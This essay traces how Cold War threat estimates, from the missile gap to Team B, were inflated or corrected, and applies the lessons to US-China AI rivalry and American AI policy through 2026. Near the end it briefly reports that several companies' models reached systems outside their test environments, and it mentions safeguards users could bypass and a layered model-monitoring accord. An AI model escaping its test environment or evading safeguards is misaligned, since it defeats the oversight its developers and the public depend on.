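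Congress reacted badly to honest revisions. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, presented lower figures in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed. Analysts had moved from asking what the Soviet Union could build to asking what it probably would build. The new approach was better, but it looked to the senators like a way of making the problem disappear.

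Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers. In a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, officials conceded soon afterwards that this was probably too high, while different agencies' figures ranged from "a few" to 125. The September estimate, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, cut the number to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, putting it at about 50.

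By then the United States was well ahead, but it kept building missiles. President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and asked Congress for more missiles in the spring of 1961, before the September estimate. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By Gresham's account, Strategic Air Command had wanted ten times as many. David Halberstam reports in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought 950 was the smallest number he could safely take to Congress.

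McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. His claim had some basis, since missiles ordered in 1961 would face the Soviet forces of 1965, and the September estimate gave no figures beyond mid-1963. But it did forecast 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, and the true number was 91. The government had a good estimate in time to slow the buildup, and Halberstam's story suggests that politics mattered more than the estimate did.

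### Team B

US analysts overestimated the Soviet missile force in 1960, then underestimated it for much of the decade. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* shows that in 1963 they found no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying even to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly 1,500 intercontinental missile launchers, compared with 1,054 for the United States. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes the underestimates to analysts' failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

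The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed an experiment to correct this, called competitive analysis, in which teams of analysts would compete with each other. William Colby, who then ran the CIA, put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed. In 1976 three outside groups, together known as Team B, received the same secret data as the government's own analysts. Two studied technical questions, and the third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present.

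Pipes's group argued, in a report now available as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that American analysts had been interpreting Soviet weapons according to American ideas about nuclear war. Americans believed that neither side could win such a war, so they assumed Soviet planners wanted only enough weapons to deter one. Pipes's group thought the Soviet Union was building forces to fight, survive and win one.

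Senators who reviewed the exercise disagreed about whether it had been fair. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) praised the two technical groups but found that the membership of Pipes's group had predetermined its conclusions. The CIA had also sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and somebody had leaked one-sided accounts to the press.

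Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to challenge a consensus, which required people who disagreed with it. He suggested that a similar exercise in 1962 would have needed a team of missile-gap sceptics. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had tried to judge the quality of two estimates without asking which was correct. An official comment in the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* accepted the criticism by Pipes's group that intelligence agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives, but found its charge of consistent underestimation far too simple. In a sympathetic introduction to extracts from Team B's report, the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist in American assessments.

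Wallop's question had no good answer for about thirty years, until Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of a senior Soviet defence official to check American estimates. Missile accuracy mattered most, because only accurate missiles could destroy American missiles in their concrete silos. The standard measure of accuracy is the radius within which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure means a more accurate missile.

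| Subject | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 470 m before Team B, about 400 m after | 650–700 m |
| Accuracy of the improved models tested from 1977 | 220–280 m | 350–400 m |
| Warheads on intercontinental missiles in the 1980s | About 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500 planned |
| Blast pressure that the strongest silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 |

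The original estimate had already overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the revision after Team B overstated it further. The error mattered more for the improved models. A warhead's ability to destroy a silo is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its miss distance, so estimating that distance at 250 metres when it is really 375 makes the warhead seem more than twice as effective against silos. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it a decade earlier.

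The government's own analysts, not Team B, produced the later figures in the table. But Team B's record on Soviet intentions is poor. The Soviet Union put most of its effort into missiles that could survive an attack and strike back, and it abandoned a guided warhead that would have been ideal for a first strike. Podvig attributes the buildup mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry, which chose three similar missiles partly to keep rival design bureaus happy. Like the RAND analysts who misjudged where Soviet bombers would go, Team B treated the Soviet Union as a single decision-maker rather than several organisations.

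Podvig says that alarm over vulnerable American silos opened the way for new weapons, including the MX missile. Team B's contribution is harder to determine, and is the subject of *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Several Team B members took posts under President Reagan, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have raised military spending anyway. In 1983 a presidential commission judged a disarming Soviet strike virtually impossible. It then recommended placing the MX in existing silos, whose supposed vulnerability had helped to justify the missile.

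### How interest groups inflate a threat

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia University, offers an explanation for such episodes in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Armed services, arms makers and other groups gain a great deal from a larger military effort, while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else. These groups also control much of the information about the threat. They can't ask the public for money just because they want it, so they argue that national survival requires the spending.

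No single group can usually get its way alone, so the groups support each other's programmes. The resulting policy is more ambitious than any of them would have chosen. They justify it with shared strategic myths, such as the claim that the rival will soon have a brief chance to strike and that only immediate action can prevent this. Over time, leaders may come to believe their own propaganda, or younger officials may grow up taking it for granted.

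The missile gap fits the first part of this account well. Bird and Bird observe that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. In a 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which had less to gain from a missile race, expected about 50. The true figure was 4. Self-interest may explain why the Air Force's estimate was so much higher than the others, but the Army and Navy's overestimate looks like ignorance.

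Snyder's theory also does not easily explain the years in between. The same services wanted money throughout the 1960s, yet official estimates of Soviet missile forces were too low in that period. The theory better explains how advocates use an assessment than how analysts reach one. It may fit the Soviet side better, because Podvig found that design bureaus and ministries pushed a buildup that nobody in the leadership could easily stop. American advocates then cited that buildup as proof of a Soviet plan.

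Snyder thought democracies were less prone to this than states run by a few powerful groups, because voters who pay the costs can object. Secrecy weakened that check in the late 1950s. Eisenhower had doubts about the missile gap but couldn't publish the U-2 photographs that supported them, while his opponents could quote leaked estimates.

### Making the Soviet Union spend on defence

The Office of Net Assessment paid more attention to how Soviet institutions behaved. Its best-known argument relied on the Soviet habit of responding to new American bombers by building more air defences. A surface-to-air missile had only one use, while a bomber could also be used in wars elsewhere. The defences couldn't protect the Soviet Union anyway, because American ballistic missiles would fly over them.

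In July 1976 Marshall and his deputy, James Roche, wrote an internal Pentagon paper on competing with the Soviet Union. As well as diagnosing the competition, it proposed getting the Soviets to spend their money on less threatening forces. This was an argument for building new bombers such as the B-1, even if few would reach their targets.

There is good evidence for the Soviet habit. The Gaither panel estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union had about 10,000 air-defence fighters and more than 3,600 anti-aircraft missile launching pads. The Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–3–61* reports 350 to 400 sites for one type of missile alone, each with six launchers, and predicts about 500 sites by mid-1962. The United States cut its air defences to a fraction of their former size once missiles had overtaken bombers. The difference was partly sensible, because the Soviet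 Union faced far more bombers, but it still supports Marshall's view that Soviet institutions found it hard to stop.

The same figures weaken the claim that American strategy caused the spending. The Soviet Union had built much of its air-defence system before the Office of Net Assessment existed, in response to bombers that the United States had bought for other reasons. To show that the strategy had an effect, a historian would have to show that Soviet air-defence spending rose because of bombers that the United States built partly because of the office's argument.

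President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, a year after Marshall and Roche's paper, so the paper's argument for the bomber did not persuade the first president who had to decide whether to build it. Reagan revived the B-1 in 1981, but he had also campaigned on rebuilding the armed forces, and members of Congress wanted the jobs. The Soviet Union kept improving its air defences after the cancellation, partly because the United States was building cruise missiles instead.

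Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who both worked for Marshall, give him considerable credit in *The Last Warrior* (2015). Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, has argued that Marshall's admirers claim too much for him. Desch's scepticism seems justified on the bomber strategy, at least until Soviet budget records show otherwise.

Marshall's work on total Soviet military spending was probably more valuable. In the early 1970s the CIA thought defence took 6 to 8% of the Soviet economy. In 1976 it raised its estimate to between 11 and 13%. Marshall thought even that was too low, partly because he believed the CIA overstated the size of the economy. Later estimates have been as high as a quarter.

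The estimated Soviet military burden, or the share of the economy spent on the military, could rise without the army being any larger. If an army costs 12 units to maintain and the economy produces 100, the burden is 12%. If the economy produces only 60, the same army takes 20%. The 1976 revision mostly reflected higher costs for weapons that analysts had already counted, which implied that Soviet industry was less efficient than they had thought. Supporters of an American buildup could present the new percentage as evidence of Soviet determination. American officials who believed they had time could equally have concluded that the Soviet Union was wearing itself out, which is a reason for patience.

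It is also unclear how much extra Soviet spending the American buildup provoked. The CIA concluded in 1983 that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, with almost no growth in weapons purchases. American programmes therefore do not appear to have been driving the Soviet government into ruinous new spending. The defence burden surely hurt the Soviet economy, but so did central planning and the collapse of oil prices in the mid-1980s.

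### The war scare of 1983

A strategy that works by frightening a rival may frighten it too much. From 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, searched worldwide for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Later that month a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles in flight, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a malfunction. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert.

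American officials disagreed about how close this came to war. In a 1984 estimate, intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not really expected an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the body behind Team B, reviewed the evidence in 1990 and thought the United States might have unknowingly put relations on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that accounts of the danger in November are heavily exaggerated. These doubts concern Able Archer more than the airliner or the false alarm, which were both dangerous in themselves.

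Marshall's office deserves little of the blame for the scare. Soviet leaders most feared fast weapons, especially the Pershing II missiles that NATO was about to deploy in West Germany in response to new Soviet missiles. Bombers were less alarming because they take hours to arrive and a president can call them back. Still, the bomber strategy was meant to keep the Soviet air-defence service busy, and that service shot down the airliner. Calculating how much money a rival will waste doesn't account for what its officers might do when they are nervous.

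### Counting missiles from space

Better knowledge also helped the two governments to agree on limits. Lyndon Johnson had questioned Dulles sharply in 1960. By 1967 he was president, and his government was trying to open talks on limiting missiles. That year he told an audience that satellite photographs had shown American guesses to be badly wrong, and that the country had been building things it didn't need and harbouring needless fears.

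Those talks produced two agreements in 1972. One restricted each side's defences against ballistic missiles, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. Each government would use its own satellites and other sensors to check the other's compliance, and both promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or hide launchers.

An earlier treaty also suggests that this ability to check mattered. In 1963 the two countries banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow.

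Satellite counts alone were not enough to produce limits, however. The United States had them throughout the 1960s but reached no agreement on launchers until the Soviet Union had caught up. Domestic politics also helped bring about an agreement, since the Senate came within one vote of stopping the American missile-defence programme in 1969. The American government mostly used its years in the lead to build more weapons, although defenders of net assessment would hope that a government that knew it was far ahead might offer limits earlier.

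The negotiators also left a large gap by limiting launchers but not the number of warheads each missile could carry. The United States was ahead in fitting several independently aimed warheads to one missile and didn't want to give up that advantage. Moscow also rejected the inspections that the United States requested as part of a ban on these warheads. The Soviet Union began deploying its own version on bigger missiles in 1974 and had more than 3,000 such warheads by the end of the decade. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

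The United States misjudged its lead in multiple warheads. In 1970, a comparison of the two sides would have shown a clear American advantage, and a short-sighted reader would have concluded that a limit could only hurt. An analyst looking ten years ahead might have noticed that the advantage was temporary and that the Soviet Union's larger missiles could eventually carry more warheads. The United States declined to limit these weapons while it was ahead, and they later alarmed Team B.

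### Accuracy, audience and timing

Satellites can find a large data centre, much as they found missile silos. They can't show which model it is training or how capable the model is, just as they couldn't show how accurate a warhead was. By 1976 American analysts broadly agreed on how many missiles the Soviet Union had and were arguing instead about the missiles' accuracy and Soviet intentions. A dispute about Chinese AI will probably also focus on what outsiders can't measure.

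The public can check some claims about AI much more easily than it could check claims about missiles in 1957. Anyone with the right equipment can test a published Chinese model, so exaggerated claims about it may not last long. Claims about unreleased models are harder to judge, because the developers hold most of the evidence and also lobby the government. Selective leaks would be less useful if officials had a summary they could publish with its uncertainties included. Eisenhower never had one for the missile gap.

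Timing is the least encouraging part of the comparison. It took about four years to correct the mistaken belief in a missile gap, and about thirty to get a good check on estimates of Soviet missile accuracy. If the American lead in AI is around seven months, a correction that took as long would come after several generations of models. Marshall's approach is also slow by design because it involves identifying habits that last for decades, and Chinese AI companies haven't existed long enough to have many.

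Mistakes may also have different consequences. American overestimates mostly led to more missiles, which were expensive and dangerous but usually went unused. Officials who overestimate China's AI could instead skip safety tests on a system that then goes straight into use. A strategy of provoking the rival would also be riskier. The money the Soviet Union wasted on radars did Americans little harm, but if American pressure led a Chinese company to rush out a system it couldn't control, that system could harm Americans too.

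## How has rivalry with China shaped American decisions on AI?

American officials have cited competition with China both when blocking chip exports and when allowing them, and both when rejecting safety rules and when introducing one. The rivalry clearly influences their decisions, but it rarely explains on its own why they chose one policy over another. Most internal papers on AI will stay secret for years, so the best evidence of why officials acted is usually the order of events and the details of the documents they signed.

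### Chip controls

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI. According to Transformer, the commission asked for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

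The commission compared the two countries' talent, hardware and military use of AI. It didn't follow Marshall's rule against prescribing policy, and some members worked for companies that stood to gain from its advice. It urged speed, but it also wanted better testing of military AI and a promise from China and Russia that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The evidence linking the report to this decision is fairly good. Jason Matheny served on the commission before advising the White House on technology, and Transformer cites a WIRED account that traces the controls to him and a few colleagues.

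The administration went further than the commission, which had wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. Unlike a two-generation lead, that goal can never be fully met. The commission's comparison doesn't explain this change.

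Fear of losing a race to AGI does not fully explain the controls either. The official reasons for them were China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its own people. Transformer says that concern about AGI was part of the motive, but that this concern grew among senior officials after ChatGPT's release, which came a month after the controls. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2019 and 2020, so officials also knew how to use such restrictions.

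Slowing a rival down is different from racing, and in principle it gives the leader more time for safety. The Biden administration used some of that time to require, in an executive order of October 2023, that developers of the largest models tell the government the results of their safety tests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a report that Biden's senior advisers privately put beating China above everything else, but the 2023 order suggests that other concerns still mattered. In his farewell address, which Abiri cites, Biden both asked for safeguards and insisted that America must lead.

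### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended racing to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It listed this first among its recommendations for the year. No other official American document calls for racing so openly.

The commission's annual report contained extensive research on Chinese trade, industry and military power, but very little evidence that China had a crash programme to build AGI. Although the commission does make serious assessments, it therefore did not base its boldest recommendation on one.

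Congress doesn't appear to have created the project. The nearest thing to it is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by declaring that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. It borrows the commission's comparison to the Manhattan Project for a much more ordinary programme, which is meant to use government laboratories, data and computers to speed up scientific research.

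The government had little need for an AGI project of its own, because American companies were already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Some of Trump's advisers also rejected the idea that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI, called it a harmful distraction. Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the rivalry with China very seriously, but they argued in their 2025 strategy with Dan Hendrycks that a government AGI project would provoke China to retaliate.

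### California's safety bill

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to run safety tests before releasing any AI model that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI" (quoted in Transformer).

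The website's claim was a slogan. Opponents of the bill don't seem to have published the estimates needed to support it: how long the tests would delay a model, how much of that delay would have happened anyway, and how far behind the Chinese companies were.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In his veto message, he objected that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and so might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. He didn't mention China. Newsom may have had unstated reasons, but the obvious one is that most of the companies are in his state, and he would have wanted to keep them there even if China had no AI industry.

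A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By then politicians were talking even more about the race with China. The different outcomes probably had more to do with what the bills required of companies than with China.

### The Action Plan and the states

The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed American investors and officials. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". Sacks was using R1 as a new argument for a decision that Trump had made before the model came out.

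In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan calls for removing regulations, building data centres faster, discouraging state rules and getting government departments to buy more AI. Its first line declares a race for global dominance, but the plan offers hardly any comparison of the two countries to support this. Four months earlier, American intelligence agencies had judged in their annual threat assessment that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement describes a contest for influence over several years and doesn't support the idea that whoever builds the best model first will win for good.

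The plan is the best American example of rivalry talk and racing going together, since it removes rules in the name of beating China. But it also recommends some restraint, through research on making AI easier to understand and control, tests of leading models for national security risks, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The plan may include these safeguards, despite its focus on winning, because they cost companies little.

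Appeals to rivalry with China had failed more clearly earlier the same month, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban's supporters had argued that a patchwork of rules would help China, as had the American Edge Project, a lobbying group funded by Meta, in its campaigns. Many of the senators who voted to remove the ban also talked about beating China, but they wanted to protect children, artists and the powers of their own states. In December Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws without waiting for Congress. Ferguson describes the result as a federal government that resists what the states do and leaves the problem to Congress.

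Republicans and Democrats both describe AI as a race. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win too. Abiri cites these remarks and argues that such talk has encouraged deregulation. The vote on state laws suggests that it encourages deregulation mainly when the people in charge already want fewer rules.

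### Opposite policies on chips

Both sides of the argument over selling chips to China have used the rivalry framing, which is the clearest sign that it doesn't dictate a policy. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with Biden's export controls. In July it said the sales could resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger this caused among national security experts in Washington, while the administration was publicly saying it meant to win the race. In December Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the much more powerful H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

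The disagreement is about what winning would mean:

| Who | What winning means | Policy on chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's advisers | Reaching powerful AI well ahead of China | Restrict them |
| Anthropic | Democracies building powerful AI first | Restrict them more tightly |
| Nvidia | The world building on American technology | Sell them |
| Sacks | The world running on American chips and software | Sell some of them |

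Selling chips to China helps a rival reach the finish line if the race ends at AGI, but if the contest is for market share and has no end point, refusing to sell leaves customers to Huawei. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. The administration applied the same reasoning to the rest of the world in a July 2025 order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). Outside the government, R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* makes a similar case, blaming badly explained export controls for pushing other countries towards local suppliers.

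A careful assessment could help to settle this by estimating how many good chips Huawei can make, how quickly it would make more if Nvidia stayed away, and how much Chinese companies could do with the H200 in the meantime. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that officials had allowed the sales partly because they thought Huawei already offered comparable systems. If so, they had at least compared the two sides' products, but that comparison leaves out how many each side can supply.

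The decision also had simpler reasons. Nvidia wanted the revenue, the Treasury would get a share, and Trump was trying to keep a trade truce with Beijing. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that a government's strategy in this contest depends on its internal features as well as on outside threats. The chip decisions fit their argument well. China's ambitions changed little between October 2022 and December 2025, but the American president, his advisers and the companies they listened to all changed.

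### The June safety order

In 2026 the Trump administration began to add safeguards. The change owed much to Mythos, a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release to the public. According to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), the model helped inspire a proposed order on AI safety. In May Trump backed away from the proposal, reportedly for competitive reasons.

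The postponement is the strongest evidence in the American record for critics of the rivalry framing. A safeguard with support inside the government stalled because somebody thought it might hold the country back. But the delay lasted only weeks, and on 2 June Trump signed an order on the same subject. Worry about competition didn't prevent this second proposal, though it may have weakened it.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to create secret tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners,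 such as operators of critical infrastructure. Officials may not use this section of the order to create any compulsory licence.

The order never names China. It refers to "adversaries" who steal American ideas, and it gives national security and "global AI dominance" as the aims of its cybersecurity work. Officials were using the language of winning to promote a delay. A separate fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way for the United States to stay dominant.

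American models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average, and thirty days is about a seventh of that. Nothing in the order suggests that anyone worked out whether the country could spare that time, though defenders of net assessment would like to think someone did. The only assessment the order requires is of what American models can do in cyberattacks. It leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, the shared risks that worry many researchers most.

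How voluntary the arrangement is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* calls the companies "voluntold". Ten days after the signing, the government acted against one of them without a licensing law.

### Export controls against an American company

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its two most advanced models. The government feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the government had to rely on export law because the United States has no AI safety law. The models returned on 1 July.

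The US government described AI as a race, yet it took the country's best models off the market for almost three weeks. It based that decision on whether particular safeguards worked, and there is no sign that it considered any comparison with China. If officials always put speed first, they would have left the models on the market and told Anthropic to fix them in the meantime.

The rivalry did contribute the legal tool. Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries, and they turned out to be the quickest way to stop an American company from offering a model to anyone. This fits Bradford and colleagues' argument that domestic institutions shape strategy, since a government with a safety regulator would probably have used the regulator. One drawback of export law is that it treats danger as a matter of who has the model, but a model with weak safeguards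 may be dangerous in American hands too.

Politics may also have played a part, since Anthropic had opposed the administration over chip sales and Sacks had often attacked the company. But the government also asked OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. That request makes a personal grudge a less likely explanation. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, has since called the arrangement a licensing system in practice.

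### Trump refuses to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months AI could direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft seemed to agree. Amodei didn't think one company could do this alone. He wanted democratic governments to agree on safety standards and to negotiate with authoritarian ones, including China.

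Trump refused within days. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He did not base the refusal on a new assessment. Defenders of net assessment hope that a leading country will draw the opposite conclusion from its lead.

The rivalry framing probably explains this in part, but Trump gave other reasons that would have led him to the same conclusion. He called the danger a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world. Someone who believes that has no reason to slow down, even without a rival. He also thinks that light regulation helps the economy. And he questioned the companies' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that could ruin them.

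Sacks, who had by then left his post, responded by accusing Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect the leading companies from newer competitors. He added that any company frightened of its own models could slow down without permission, and that Anthropic would face huge legal claims if its products enabled a serious cyberattack. Sacks was right that Anthropic could act alone, but he didn't address Amodei's reason for wanting everyone to act together, which was that a company that paused alone would lose its place to a competitor.

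The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down cooperation despite some progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. A leader who refuses to slow down only because his rival won't should welcome an agreement that binds them both, so fear of China's speed can't be Trump's whole reason. He may have thought that China would cheat, or that there was nothing worth making an agreement about.

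### The "super intelligence" order and the accord

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name covers everything from chatbots to software that sorts tax forms and does not refer to superintelligence in the usual sense. The only consultation mentioned in the order was a poll on Trump's own social network, in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured the name (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress.

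The order is purely rhetorical and by itself neither speeds up nor slows down AI development. It may cause trouble later, because Chinese officials who read that America intends to lead in "super intelligence" will have to work out whether this means a dangerous new project or the same products as before.

On the same day, Trump and six technology leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company that trains advanced models should monitor what they can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

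The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The meeting also covered the energy and data centres that bigger models will need, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

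Trump endorsed outside audits two weeks after refusing a slowdown. Recent events explain this better than rivalry does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, and the accord calls for companies to stop models from hacking "in unintended ways". Midterm elections were also five weeks away, and voters were growing more hostile to AI. The administration was willing to accept safeguards that left the pace of development to the companies, but not a coordinated delay.

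### Who promoted the race, and why?

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to get what it wants from government. It follows the story through advertisements, testimony to Congress, policy submissions, contracts, donations and the careers of officials, and examines what the person telling it wanted each time. Liu sets out much of the argument in the article for Transformer.

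In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about a data scandal, warned that restrictions on facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence suppliers then cited the threat from China to argue for more military AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale AI, two of the most vocal suppliers, won large contracts. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, later bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

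OpenAI has long used the story of a race with China to seek government support. According to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. When the White House asked for comments on the Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to it, including weaker copyright limits on training data. Greg Brockman, who signed the September accord for OpenAI, had helped launch a political fund of more than $100 million that opposes policies it says would help China gain superiority in AI.

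Another group of promoters in Liu's account did not want fewer rules. They feared what would happen if an authoritarian government built AGI first, and they mainly asked for controls on chips. The group included Anthropic, RAND, CSET and Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that funded both RAND and CSET. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which makes Liu more credible in naming it among those responsible.

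Documents like these can show who used an argument and what they hoped to gain, but they are much weaker evidence that the argument worked. Palantir might have won its contracts because its software was good, and several American cities banned police use of facial recognition despite Zuckerberg's warning. A stronger test would compare how often similar proposals succeeded when lobbyists connected them with China and when they didn't. The defeat of the ban on state laws would count as a failure for the lobbyists, and the veto of SB 1047 would count as a success only if their argument about China had influenced Newsom.

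Others place more of the responsibility on governments. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature and finds that the narrative is driven mainly by state officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a security issue and see it as useful for both war and ideological competition. The Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 support both accounts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry. Senators raised it too. Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce the Communist Party's values, and asked how America could promote AI that supports open societies.

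One witness at those hearings, Rijul Gupta, who ran the company DeepMedia AI, made a version of the argument that had nothing to do with speed. He urged senators not to adopt the kind of regulations that China had put in place. On that view, a rule is suspect because China has a similar one, however far ahead the United States is.

The obvious reply to *When the Chips are Down* is that people can profit from a threat they sincerely believe in. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his warning about China in 2024 and then started an investment fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that buys shares in energy, chips and data centres. Someone who honestly expected a huge race to build data centres would make the same investments, so they don't show that the essay was just an advertisement. Liu accepts that some of the promoters are true believers with legitimate concerns.

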